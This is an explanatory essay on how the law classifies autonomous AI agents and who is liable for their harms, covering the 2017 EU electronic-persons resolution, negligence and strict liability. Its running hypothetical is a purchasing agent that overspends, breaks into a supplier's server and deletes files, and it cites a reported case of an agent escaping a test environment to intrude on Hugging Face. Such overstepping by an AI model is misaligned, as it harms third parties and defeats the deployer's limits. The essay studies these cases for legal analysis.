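# Legal categories for autonomous AI agents and their consequences for accountability

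## Why does it matter which legal category an AI agent falls into?

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as buying goods or writing and running code, without human approval of each step. Companies use agents for market research, purchasing and travel bookings. While doing this work, an agent can do things that would be civil or criminal wrongs if a human did them, as the legal scholar Kolt points out in *Superintelligence and Law* (2026). The law then has to determine who is responsible and who pays.

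Whom a claimant can hold liable for harm done by an AI agent depends partly on whether the law treats the agent as property, as an instrument through which somebody acts, or as a legal person with limited capacities. A legal person is anything the law lets hold rights and duties in its own name, such as a human being or a company. Property and instruments cannot owe money, so a claimant harmed by one must find a legal person behind it. If the agent is itself a legal person, it can owe the money, and the claim may stop there even if the agent has nothing to pay with.

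### Persons and things

The division between persons and things comes from Roman law, which put slaves in both categories. They were persons because they were human and things because they were owned, as Aiwanger (2026) notes in the course *Animal Rights Law*. The division is stricter in modern legal systems. In most of them, an entity either has rights and duties or has none, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) write in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*. When a thing does damage, courts look for a person who is legally responsible, such as an owner or a manufacturer. If there is none, the event is an "act of god" and the victim bears the loss.

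Human beings are natural persons because they are human. Every other legal person is a juridical person, whose status a legal system has chosen to confer. Companies are the usual example, but *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) also lists temples in India and a river in New Zealand. Companies were given this status mostly for practical reasons. From the medieval guilds onwards, legal personality let an enterprise outlive its members and limited their risk. It also lets a creditor sue one defendant instead of many shareholders. Theorists still disagree about what a company is (a shorthand for agreements among its members, a creation of the state, or a real entity with interests of its own), but courts have not had to settle the question.

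A company also has people who act for it. Directors make decisions, employees carry them out, and when a court orders a company to do something, it can count on some human to obey. Alexander and colleagues observe that the legal person for a river is likewise an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river, while the water itself remains a thing. Legal personhood also doesn't depend on having a mind. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that New Zealand's law on the Whanganui River doesn't treat the river as conscious.

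A legislature could make elephants legal persons, as New Zealand did with a river, but courts in the United States have declined to do so themselves. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), the Colorado Supreme Court rejected a petition to move five elderly elephants from a zoo to a sanctuary. Seven biologists had given evidence about elephants' self-awareness, empathy and long memories, which the court did not need to dispute. The petitioner urged the court to apply the common law, the rules courts have built up through their decisions. The court instead relied on a Colorado statute on unlawful detention, which is open to any "person", a word that state law defines to include corporations, trusts and partnerships. It held that elephants fall outside the statute "no matter how cognitively, psychologically, or socially sophisticated they may be".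 It also refused to use autonomy as a test, because the protection follows from being a person and not from having certain abilities. A Connecticut court, in a decision the Colorado judges cited, had also reasoned that elephants cannot bear duties.

The law can protect something and still treat it as a thing. By Aiwanger's count, eighteen states, mostly in Europe, have written into their civil codes that animals are not things. The German code still applies the rules on things to animals unless another provision sets a different rule. A legal category can also limit compensation, as it did in a judgment that the Court of Justice of the European Union announced in *Air carrier liability* (2025). A passenger's dog escaped on its way to the hold of an Iberia flight from Buenos Aires to Barcelona. The court held that a pet counts as baggage, so the limit on an airline's liability for lost baggage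 applied, however attached the owner was to the dog.

Alexander and colleagues found in 2025 that every jurisdiction that had ruled on the question classed AI systems as objects, the same category as dogs. They think this is right for present systems but argue that some future ones, if sufficiently humanlike, might belong with natural persons. The elephant case suggests that greater autonomy will not turn an AI agent from an object into a person in law unless a legislature decides that it should.

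### Three categories and two meanings of "agent"

An AI agent that is property has no legal rights or duties, so it cannot be directly liable for harm. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes this as the current law. Anyone the agent harms must therefore show why some person should pay, either because that person did something wrong or because a rule makes them pay regardless of fault.

An AI agent can also count as an instrument through which a person acts. Chesterman compares it to a pen, whose slip binds the writer. The law then treats what the software did as the owner's own act, whether or not the owner was careless. Lawyers call this attribution, and electronic contracting already works largely this way. An instrument is still a thing, so some scholars separate the question of what an AI agent is from the question of whose act its conduct counts as.

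A limited legal person could, like a company, own assets, make contracts and be a defendant in court, but it would not have the rights that human beings have by nature. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a similar status, "electronic person", for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. Supporters hope that a claimant would then always have somebody to sue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* takes as a model maritime law, which allows the authorities to arrest a ship and a claimant to sue the ship itself. Alexander and colleagues read such actions more narrowly, as a way for the court to gain power over property whose owner is absent or unknown, without supposing that the ship did wrong. If they are right, the example shows only that a claimant can sometimes reach an asset without finding its owner, which does not require creating a new legal person.

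Chesterman worries that making an AI system a legal person could let the people responsible for it avoid liability. If a self-driving car were its own legal person, the manufacturer could argue that the car should pay, and the car might own nothing. He thinks most legal systems could create such persons, but that none should do so for now.

The word "agent" adds a difficulty because computer science and law use it differently. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, found both uses in the 21 peer-reviewed papers they reviewed. In computing, an agent is a system that pursues goals independently. In law, an agent, here called a "legal agent", is a person who acts for another, the principal, and under the principal's control, as a buyer does for a department store. Most law on delegation presumes that both parties are legally recognised actors (*Regulating Agentic Artificial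 Intelligence*, The Regulatory Review). A purchasing program can therefore be an AI agent without being a legal agent.

### The routes to liability

Someone who has suffered a loss must bring the claim under one of a few established legal routes. The broadest is negligence, which requires the claimant to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused reasonably foreseeable harm. In the classic British case, *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a ginger beer maker owed that duty to a woman who drank from a bottle and found a snail in it, even though she had never dealt with him.

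Under strict liability, a person can be liable for harm without having been careless. Where the law imposes it on dog owners, the owner of a dog that bites a postman pays even after taking every sensible precaution. Product liability usually works the same way. If a faulty wire in a new kettle sets fire to a kitchen, the manufacturer pays, and the householder need not prove that anyone at the factory was careless. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, says in *AI and the Law* (2025) that one purpose of the rule is to put responsibility on those in the supply chain who can best reduce the harm and insure against it.

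Under vicarious liability, one person pays for another's wrong. If a delivery driver carelessly knocks down a cyclist while working, his employer pays, however well it chose and trained him. Whether anyone can be vicariously liable for an AI agent's actions depends on the agent's legal category. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law for new technology, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement of the existing law by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. Whittaker, one of the experts who supported the drafting, summarises its position in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, saying that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does because AI is not a legal person. An employer can still be liable for a human employee who acts wrongfully while using an AI system.

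A claim for breach of contract depends on a promise. For example, a mill that promises a bakery flour for Monday but delivers it on Thursday owes the bakery for the bread it could not sell. The companies that build, supply and use an AI agent can agree by contract in advance who bears which risk, but a stranger whom the agent harms usually has no contract with any of them.

If no route fits, there is a liability gap, meaning that somebody suffers harm and no existing rule makes anyone pay. The Law Commission cautions that a gap calls for reform only if it defeats the purposes for which the law imposes liability, since humans and companies also do plenty of harm for which nobody is liable. Writers on AI often leave out this caution.

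### Foreseeability and control

Several of these routes depend partly on what somebody could have foreseen or controlled. Both are harder to establish when software chooses its own steps. The Law Commission gives the example of a household robot designed to recognise people and avoid hurting them. It never hurt anyone in an enormous number of tests, but in one home it injures an infant while cleaning. Nobody can find out why, though it may have mistaken the child for rubbish.

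The makers would argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen this. On the Commission's analysis, that argument is weaker than it looks, because the law does not require a defendant to foresee the exact mechanism or even to think the harm likely, and a robot that moves about the same rooms as a child might foreseeably hurt the child somehow. But the family's negligence claim will still fail if the makers took all reasonable precautions, because they then breached no duty.

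The Commission also raises the possibility that this reasoning makes every harm caused by an unpredictable system foreseeable, since anyone who releases such a system can foresee that it will do something unpredicted. The test would then no longer distinguish between cases. According to the Taskforce's statement, as Freshfields quotes it in *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), it is "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for an AI system's autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Liability may then depend on how a court describes the kind of act. A judge who describes the robot's act as hurting someone in the house will probably find it foreseeable, but one who describes it as mistaking an infant for rubbish may not.

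Control is also difficult because it is divided among several companies. The developer makes the underlying AI model, the provider builds the model into an AI agent and supplies it, and the deployer uses the agent for its own purposes. Often more firms are involved. In the Law Commission's example of a system for medical diagnosis, the healthcare provider can stop using the system at once but may have had little influence over its design. The firm that prepared the training data may have influenced the system a great deal, but it has no contact with patients.

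Alexander and colleagues say that holding a dog's owner liable seems fair because the owner should know that dogs bite and how to prevent it. The deployer of a general-purpose AI agent has no such short list of risks to guard against.

### Three tests of accountability

"Accountability" can mean that the victim gets compensation, that someone has a reason to prevent the harm, or that a court or regulator can make someone explain what happened and correct it. A comparison of legal categories needs to separate these meanings, because an arrangement can achieve one without another. A public fund that paid every victim out of general taxation would compensate everybody but give companies no reason to build safer agents. A fine gives the company a reason to take care, but the victim receives nothing. A firm that hands over all its records and then goes bankrupt has explained what happened but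 can't compensate its victims.

Prevention also depends on whether the person who bears the cost can change how the agent is built or used. Computer science may help with explanation. Desai and Riedl, in an article that The Regulatory Review summarises, propose that developers build agents that set out a plan before acting and can account for their behaviour afterwards, so that users can catch and correct mistakes. Such accounts would be useful evidence, but the test also requires a person with a duty to give the explanation and the power to alter the system.

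### A purchasing agent exceeds its instructions

The case that follows is an invention. A wholesaler uses an AI agent to buy its stock. The agent comes from a provider, which built it on a developer's model. The wholesaler, as deployer, tells the agent to buy stock for up to €50,000. The agent then does this:

- (a) It signs a contract for €400,000.
- (b) It enters a supplier's server to look for prices and damages the server, which costs the supplier €2 million.
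- (c) It destroys private files that belong to one of the supplier's customers. Restoring them costs €3,000.

Nobody told the agent to do any of these things or foresaw that it would. The break-in is plausible. According to *AI liability enters the real world*, by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that an AI agent had escaped a test environment and intruded on the AI platform Hugging Face without direct human instruction.

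The contract is for eight times the limit, but the seller wants to be paid and may not have known there was a limit. The supplier's €2 million loss may exceed the wholesaler's assets. The customer has the clearest grievance but the least reason to sue, because €3,000 would not pay for much expert evidence on why the agent deleted the files. All three can bring claims against the wholesaler, the provider and the developer. If the law made the agent a limited legal person, they could also sue the agent, and the other defendants would have an incentive to blame it.

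## What did the European Parliament propose in 2017, and why was it not adopted?

The European Parliament cannot introduce an EU law itself. It can ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose one, but the Commission may refuse if it gives its reasons, according to EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017). One such request, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), made the idea of electronic persons well known. In this resolution of 16 February, members asked for a directive, an EU law that each member state carries out through its own legislation. The directive would mainly settle who pays when a robot does harm.

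The Parliament asked the Commission to explore six legal solutions when it assessed the effects of the future directive. The sixth was to create a status of "electronic persons" in the long run. This request is often misread as a vote to make robots legal persons. An annex sets out what the directive should contain, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, but it doesn't mention electronic persons. The Commission could therefore have proposed everything in the annex without creating that status.

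### Delvaux's draft and the committee's changes

The original proposal was more ambitious. Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg member of the Socialists and Democrats group, was the rapporteur, the member who drafts a text and steers it through the Parliament. In the first version of *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, dated 31 May 2016, Delvaux (2016) argued that autonomy made the ordinary liability rules insufficient and that new rules should focus on how a machine could be "partly or entirely" responsible for what it did. She thought it increasingly urgent to decide whether robots should have a legal status.

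Several of her proposals fit together, although she listed most of them as separate options to study:

- The more autonomous a robot was, the less responsible other parties should be for it. A long "education" would, however, increase the responsibility of the robot's "teacher".
- The most sophisticated robots could become electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations", including a duty to make good any damage they caused.
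- A compensation fund could also receive investments, donations and payments for a robot's services.
- Where a robot had such a fund, a claimant could recover for damage to property only up to the fund's limits. Other kinds of harm, such as injury, would have no such limit.

If the people liable for a robot owe less compensation as it becomes more autonomous, someone else has to pay the rest. Under this draft the robot could pay, because it could have both a legal duty to do so and an income.

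Six other committees gave opinions, and Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's files, counts 926 amendments. The Committee on Legal Affairs approved a revised text on 12 January 2017, according to European Sources Online's *Initiative on civil law rules on robotics and artificial intelligence*. Sources usually report the vote as 17 to 2, with 2 abstentions.

*Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2017), the revised text presented to the full Parliament, kept the proposal for electronic persons but removed most of the text that had supported it. The committee reversed the rule on autonomy, so that the more autonomous a robot was, or the more it could learn, the more responsibility its trainer would bear. It added that "at least at the present stage" responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. It also deleted the electronic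 person's "specific rights", postponed the idea to "the long run", and inserted "possibly" before the passage on when the status would apply.

The committee also removed the provision for the robot's income. Delvaux's draft said the fund was "not only" to guarantee compensation but also to handle money in the robot's interests. The committee deleted the second half of that sentence but left the words "not only", which remain in the resolution. As a result, the electronic person in the final text has a duty to compensate victims but no stated source of money.

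The committee also weakened Delvaux's proposal on liability, which was separate from the one on personality. Delvaux had wanted strict liability as the general rule, so that a victim would need to prove only the damage and its causal link to the robot's behaviour. In the revised text, the Commission was to choose between strict liability and a "risk management approach", which places liability on whoever can minimise the risks and deal with their consequences. For an AI agent, that might be the provider, which can build in a spending limit, or the deployer, which can switch the agent off, but the text gives no criterion for choosing between them.

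### The argument for new rules

The resolution opens with its reasons, in lettered paragraphs called recitals. In those on liability, Z to AI, members first observed that robots can now learn from experience and take "quasi-independent" decisions (Delvaux's draft called them "independent"). They defined autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out in the outside world without external control or influence. They reasoned that the more autonomous a robot is, the less it can count as a simple tool in the hands of its manufacturer, owner or user. They then asked whether robots fit any existing legal category or need a new one.

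The definition describes autonomy as "of a purely technological nature", so the argument does not depend on robots having minds. In this respect the electronic person resembles a company, which has legal personality for practical reasons.

Recital AD acknowledges that a robot cannot be liable under existing law. A victim can recover compensation if the harm can be traced to a particular human who could have foreseen and avoided it, and manufacturers, operators, owners or users could also be strictly liable. Recital AF claims that these rules fail once a robot can make autonomous decisions, because they no longer identify who must compensate the victim.

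That conclusion is too strong. Autonomy does weaken a negligence claim, since the victim may be unable to show that any human should have acted differently. Strict liability avoids this problem. Where the law makes a dog's owner pay for its bites, the victim has to find the owner but doesn't have to explain why the dog bit. A legislature could do the same for robots by making the manufacturer or owner pay. Recital AF is therefore a good reason to make somebody liable, but not a reason to choose the robot.

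Recitals AH and AI make a narrower and better point about the 1985 product liability directive, which required an injured person to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Members doubted that this would work for robots that learn from their own experience and behave in unforeseeable ways. A robot might do harm because of something it learned after the sale, and the victim would struggle to prove that it was defective when it left the factory. But changing what a victim must prove could solve this problem too, and the EU has since adopted a new Product Liability Directive.

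Recital AG goes further on contracts and calls the traditional rules "inapplicable" to machines that choose their counterparts, negotiate terms and conclude contracts. Those machines closely resemble the wholesaler's purchasing agent, even though the text dates from 2017. But "inapplicable" is an exaggeration, because the law already attributes many contracts made by software to the person who uses it. Parliament itself noted, in the resolution's passage on intellectual property, that existing legal regimes "can be readily applied to robotics", although some aspects needed specific consideration.

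### Six options

Paragraph 59 lists the solutions that the Commission was to explore:

- (a) Compulsory insurance for some categories of robots. Producers or owners would have to buy it, as car owners do.
- (b) A compensation fund. Elsewhere in the resolution, its stated job is to pay victims where no insurance cover exists.
- (c) Limited liability for a manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who contributes to a compensation fund, or who joins with others to buy insurance that guarantees compensation.
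- (d) A choice between one general fund for all smart autonomous robots and a separate fund for each category, with contributions either once, when the robot goes on the market, or throughout its life.
- (e) A public EU register. Each robot would have a number, with which anyone dealing with the robot could look up its fund, the contributors and any limit on liability for damage to property.
- (f) Electronic personality for "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots". They would be responsible for making good any damage they caused, and the status might also apply where robots take autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties.

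The first five options need no new legal person. An insurer or a fund can pay a victim while the robot remains property, just as motor insurers pay for accidents without treating the car as a person. Car insurance covers what human drivers do, but members wanted robot insurance to take account of every potential responsibility in the chain, which for an AI agent would mean the developer, the provider and the deployer.

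Option (c), which has received less attention than it deserves, would let an owner limit their liability by paying into a fund, without forming a company. Chesterman's worry that legal personality could let the people responsible for an AI system avoid liability therefore applies to this option too. If the fund were too small, the victim would bear the rest of the loss even though the robot had never become a legal person. A legislature could also grant personality without limiting the owner's liability, by making the owner liable alongside the electronic person. Any proposal of this kind has to settle separately whether the robot can be liable and whether its owner stops being liable.

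Under paragraph 52 of the Parliament's resolution, the future law should not restrict the type or amount of compensation merely because a non-human agent caused the harm. This applies only to cases "other than those of damage to property", so the owner of a damaged server might face a cap, while an infant injured by a household robot would keep a full claim.

### Human responsibility "at the present stage"

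Paragraph 56 of the resolution most directly contradicts the popular account of it. Members wanted liability to be proportional to the instructions a robot had received and to its degree of autonomy, so that the greater its autonomy or ability to learn, and the longer its training, the more responsible its trainer would be. For the time being, responsibility had to lie with a human. The annex similarly says of research ethics that humans, "not robots", are the responsible agents. That sentence was already in Delvaux's draft.

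Delvaux's original rule would have given developers an incentive to make their robots more autonomous, because doing so could have reduced their liability. The final version removes this incentive and puts more of the liability on the party that shaped the robot's behaviour, which is usually better placed to prevent harm.

The "trainer" of a modern AI agent is harder to identify. A developer trains the underlying model, a provider may train it further for a particular job, and a deployer writes the instructions. The resolution also distinguishes between skills a robot gains through training and skills that depend strictly on its own learning. The two are hard to separate in a model that is trained on large amounts of data and then chooses its own steps. A court that applied paragraph 56 to the purchasing agent would probably look to the developer and the provider before the wholesaler, who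 had given the agent a clear limit of €50,000. But the paragraph does not specify how to divide liability between the parties.

### Do software agents count as robots?

The resolution may not cover the purchasing agent. In paragraph 1, the Parliament asked the Commission to define smart robots by five characteristics. One of them, the ability to learn by itself, is optional. The other four are that the robot gains autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its environment, adapts its behaviour, is not alive and has "at least a minor physical support".

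Delvaux's draft had required "a physical support", and the committee added "at least a minor". The natural reading is that the definition covers machines such as cars, drones and care robots, but not software that buys goods online. If the server a program runs on counted as a minor physical support, the criterion would exclude no program, because every program runs on some machine.

Other passages suggest a wider scope. The introduction lists "bots" alongside robots and androids, the contract recital describes behaviour that doesn't require a body, and the annex refers to the liability "of robots and of artificial intelligence". But option (f) mentions only robots, so anyone who cites the resolution as a precedent for giving AI agents legal personality has to explain why a proposal about robots should extend to them.

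### The purchasing agent under the resolution

If the definition included the wholesaler's agent and the EU had adopted the first five options, they would have helped more with some of the losses than with others.

The seller with the €400,000 contract would gain little from paragraph 59. Its insurance and funds would cover damage that a robot causes, and an unpaid contract price is not obviously damage. Only option (f), electronic personality, covers a robot's dealings with third parties. If the agent were an electronic person, the seller's contract might be with the agent and not with the wholesaler.

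The supplier with the €2 million server would be better off if the insurance covered that much, but the resolution does not specify a minimum amount. Because the loss is property damage, a cap under option (c) could also limit the supplier's compensation.

The register would be most useful to the customer who lost files worth €3,000. The customer could look up the agent's number and find out whom to ask for payment, without first working out which company caused the deletion. The Parliament left it to the Commission to write the rules that would determine whether the fund paid small claims cheaply.

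Paragraph 59 mainly concerns compensation, but other parts of the resolution bear on prevention and explanation. Members thought that advanced robots should carry a "black box" that records every transaction and the logic behind the machine's decisions. The annex adds that investigators should have access to source code, input data and construction details when they need them. These duties would help the supplier find out why the agent broke into its server, and they don't depend on the agent's legal category. Prevention would partly depend on whether contributions under option (d) are periodic or paid once at the time of sale. Only periodic contributions could rise after accidents and so give the company a reason to fix the agent.

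### What the votes show

Sources disagree on the result of the final vote in the full Parliament. The European Parliament's official summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, lists 451 votes in favour, 138 against and 20 abstentions, and Parltrack repeats these numbers. Insurance Journal (2017) and other news reports list 396 in favour, 123 against and 85 abstentions.

The European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), the voting record published in Polish, gives the vote on the whole resolution as 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions. The other figures come from a separate vote on a single word, "strictly", in the recital about who could be strictly liable for a robot's acts, so the official summary is wrong on this point. The summary also names only three of the options in paragraph 59 (insurance, a fund and electronic persons), which makes legal personality look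 more prominent than it was.

The record also shows how members voted on individual passages:

| Question put to members | For | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the recital that traditional rules do not suffice for autonomous robots | 547 | 45 | 16 |
| Keep the statement that autonomy raises the question of robots' legal nature | 556 | 42 | 7 |
| Keep the reference to a possible new legal category | 433 | 170 | 7 |
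| Keep the word "strictly" in the recital on liability | 451 | 138 | 20 |
| Delete electronic persons from the list of options | 285 | 313 | 20 |
| Adopt the whole resolution | 396 | 123 | 85 |

Almost all members agreed that autonomous robots posed a problem for existing law, but they were split nearly in half over the remedy. If 15 of the 313 members who voted to keep the option of electronic persons had voted to delete it, it would have been removed. Those 313 did not necessarily support the idea, since the vote decided only whether the Commission should study it.

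The vote did not split along the usual left-right lines. The record lists 43 Greens for deletion and 2 against, and most liberals and most members of the conservative ECR group also voted for it. Most of Delvaux's group voted to keep the option, but Parltrack's breakdown shows its Italian members voting 17 to 4 for deletion. In the centre-right European People's Party, German members favoured deletion by 16 to 12, while Polish members opposed it by 20 to 1.

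The liberals also requested a separate vote on the words "at least at the present stage" in paragraph 56. Without those words, the Parliament would have declared that responsibility must always lie with a human. A majority voted to keep them, which left open the possibility of a robot one day being responsible.

Delvaux was unhappy with the result, mainly because of two other votes. Members had voted 302 to 288 against a recital on job losses that raised the possibility of taxing robots' work, and 328 to 286 against a passage on a possible basic income. Insurance Journal reported her disappointment that lawmakers had "refused to take account of possible negative consequences on the job market". Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* quotes her complaint about a "coalition of the right" that refused an open debate.

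Another proposal that failed that day would have let consumers claim together against the manufacturers of malfunctioning machines, which would have helped people with small losses. The committee had added it as a seventh option, but the full Parliament removed it.

### Why no electronic person followed

The Commission had little reason to act on option (f). The Parliament had asked only for a study of it, nearly deleted it, left it out of the annex, and insisted in the same resolution that, for now, humans must remain responsible. Delvaux's first draft was more forceful on this question, but the full Parliament never voted on that version.

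Some also doubted that the EU needed new law. One reply to the Parliament's request, reported in The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*, pointed out that EU legislation on robots already existed. Its examples included the directives on machinery and general product safety, proposed rules on medical devices, and aviation rules then under revision. These are largely safety rules, which can prevent accidents by setting product standards, but a stranger whose server a robot damages still needs a liability rule to get compensation. The reply therefore weakens the case for regulating robots from scratch more than it answers the liability argument.

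In 2018 Nathalie Nevejans organised an open letter against electronic personality. The signatories objected that the proposal rested on an overestimate of what robots could do. They also rejected basing the new status on any of the three existing models: the natural person, the company or the trust.

The objection about abilities is weaker now, because the OpenAI agent that intruded on Hugging Face could do considerably more than the robots of 2018. But the Parliament's argument depended on robots' behaviour being impossible to predict reliably, not on robots being very capable, and even a fairly simple machine that learns can be unpredictable. If unpredictability is a reason for new liability rules, it was already one in 2018, and greater ability does not make it a reason for legal personality.

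The objection about models has held up better because it does not depend on the state of the technology. A robot is not human, so it cannot claim the rights of a natural person. The committee had already moved away from the natural-person model when it deleted the electronic person's "specific rights". A company is a closer comparison, but it has people who can carry out a court's judgment, and option (f) names nobody who would do this for a robot.

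In a trust, a trustee holds assets for someone else's benefit and must answer for how it manages them. This could be a sensible way to run a compensation fund, and it would not require making the robot a person, because the trustee would already be a person whom a claimant could sue.

A defender of option (f) could answer that the law need not copy any existing model. Legislatures have made temples and a river legal persons, and they could require each electronic person to have a human representative and hold a minimum sum. That is true, but the representative would answer to the court and the money would pay the victim, and a legislature could impose both duties directly on the robot's owner. To justify creating the extra person, defenders would have to show some further benefit, such as allowing a claimant to sue the robot when no owner can be found.

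The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The supplier with the damaged server must therefore still look for a person behind the agent to hold liable, and its claim depends on the rules for harm caused by products and other property.

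## If an AI agent is property, who pays for the harm it does?

Current law treats an AI agent as a thing, so anyone it harms has to sue a person behind it. *Operational Agency* compares this with harm done by an animal, where the victim sues the owner or keeper because nobody can sue the animal. For an AI agent, the likely defendants are the deployer, the provider and the developer.

A rule that made "the owner" pay would be hard to apply to the wholesaler's agent in the running case, because no company owns it quite as a person owns a dog. The wholesaler may own only a subscription, the agent runs on the provider's computers, and the developer can change the underlying model overnight. Most of the law instead bases liability on what each company did, supplied or controlled.

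### What a careful deployer does

A deployer is liable in negligence if its failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. In its analysis of an AI bill, the California Legislature (2025) restates the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by a lack of "ordinary care or skill in the management of their property or person". If an AI agent is property, this rule applies to it as it does to other property.

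There is still little case law on what ordinary care requires of a firm that uses an AI agent, but that care begins with the choice of agent. A firm that gives an experimental coding agent access to its bank account has chosen badly, even if the agent writes code well. A careful firm would also read the provider's documentation and look for reports of earlier incidents.

Instructions matter too, but an instruction is a weak precaution if nothing enforces it. An agent can ignore an instruction to spend no more than €50,000 more easily than it can get round a €50,000 limit on its payment account. The wholesaler's instruction was clear, but a court could find the wholesaler careless if it also gave the agent the power to sign contracts for any amount.

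Supervision is harder to define. An employee can check an agent that makes three purchases a day, but an agent that sends thousands of requests an hour can damage a server before anyone reads the log. Supervising a fast agent therefore requires alarms, automatic stops and human approval for unusual actions. Requiring approval for every action would defeat the purpose of using an agent, and the law requires only reasonable precautions.

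American courts sometimes express this trade-off with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose restricting the wholesaler's agent to approved websites costs €4,000 a year and would prevent a €2 million loss that has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year. P × L is then €10,000, which is more than €4,000, so the wholesaler was careless not to restrict the agent. If the chance is 1 in 2,000, P × L falls to €1,000 and the wholesaler acted reasonably.

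These figures are invented, and nobody has good real ones. The result depends almost entirely on how often purchasing agents break into servers, and a court would have to guess that rate. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that one of its agents had intruded on Hugging Face, which makes it harder for a deployer to argue that the chance was close to zero.

*Operational Agency* argues that an agent's autonomy still shields its users from liability. In its example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further agents that copy large amounts of protected material. Because the request was lawful and general, it is too remote from the copying to make the user directly liable. But this example comes from copyright law, where direct infringement requires a deliberate act of copying. Negligence requires only that the deployer created an unreasonable risk of this kind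 of harm, and a vague instruction combined with wide access could be enough. Autonomy therefore protects deployers less than the example suggests, although a deployer that took sensible precautions will still not pay.

### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California's AB 316 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, which would include all three companies in the running case. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, none of them may argue in its defence that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm".

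The prohibition creates no new liability, and the law firm Baker Botts calls it narrow. A claimant who sues in negligence must still prove every element, from duty of care to causation. The defendant may still offer evidence on causation and foreseeability. Under *California Civil Code § 1714.46* (2025), it may also show how far someone else was at fault.

In a California court, the wholesaler could not argue that its agent had decided on its own to break into the server, but it could argue that nobody would have expected a purchasing agent to do that. A competent lawyer will make the second argument, which is close to the first.

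The Act does exclude one real argument, that an AI agent's own choice relieves the company of liability. When a person freely commits a wrong, courts sometimes treat that choice as a new cause, which relieves the people who made it possible. Someone who lends a neighbour a ladder, for example, doesn't usually pay for the neighbour's burglary. Courts would probably have rejected this argument for AI agents anyway, because in law a thing makes no free choices. But Baker Botts reports that some developers have tried it, and under AB 316 claimants don't have to answer it.

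### Strict liability for things, animals and dangerous activities

Under strict liability, the supplier would not have to prove what the wholesaler should have done differently. Several older rules make people strictly liable for things they keep or use, and a claimant could ask a court to extend one of them to AI agents.

France has the broadest rule. Article 1242 of its Civil Code makes people liable for harm done by things in their keeping, and a keeper can't escape liability by proving they took care. In 1941 the French courts held that a doctor was not liable for a death caused by a thief driving the doctor's stolen car, because a keeper is whoever has the use, direction and control of a thing, and the thief had taken over all three.

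The wholesaler clearly uses and directs its agent, but it shares control with the provider and the developer. In a 1956 case about exploding oxygen cylinders, France's highest court dealt with shared control by distinguishing between handling an object and controlling its internal structure. On that approach, the wholesaler would be liable for how it used the agent, and the provider or developer for how the agent works internally. But the victim would then have to find out which of the two caused the harm, the technical inquiry that strict liability should avoid. The rule also may not cover software, because French courts developed it for physical objects.

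Animals seem a better comparison, because they also act on their own and are not fully predictable. Under American common law, an owner is strictly liable for harm done by a wild animal, but for harm done by a domestic one only if the owner had reason to know that the particular animal was unusually dangerous. Some states have stricter statutes on dogs. A deployer rarely has reason to know that a particular AI agent is unusually dangerous, especially if the developer has recently replaced the underlying model.

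German law makes the keeper of a pet strictly liable for the harm it does, but the keeper of a working animal, such as a farm dog, can avoid liability by proving that they supervised it properly. An AI agent that buys goods for a wholesaler is closer to a working animal than to a pet. A German court that followed this analogy would presume that the wholesaler was careless and let it prove otherwise. That seems a reasonable compromise when only the wholesaler knows how it set up the agent.

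The old rule on straying livestock fits the break-in well. If cattle wander onto a neighbour's land and trample the crops, their owner must pay for the damage even without proof of carelessness. The wholesaler's agent likewise entered servers without permission and did damage there. But the rule protects land, and a court would be taking a large step if it extended the rule to servers without a statute.

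Dangerous activities are the weakest analogy for this case. American law applies strict liability to activities, such as blasting with explosives, that are uncommon and carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes care. Buying stock with an AI agent meets neither condition. Testing a model that can break into other companies' computers is a better candidate, since few companies do it and their precautions sometimes fail, although the harm is rarely physical.

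Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak has called for a liability act that covers testing and development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

### Who counts as a manufacturer in the EU

The EU has made manufacturers strictly liable for harm to individuals. Its *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853) replaces the 1985 directive that the Parliament criticised in 2017. It applies to products that first reach the market from 9 December 2026. An agent on sale before then remains under the old rules, unless an update or its own continued learning changes it so substantially that the law treats it as a new product.

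The directive settles an old dispute by defining software as a product. It covers software whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, so it includes an AI agent that runs on the provider's servers. Information is not a product, and neither is source code by itself. Free and open-source software is also exempt if its makers develop and supply it outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial agent is still liable for the software's defects.

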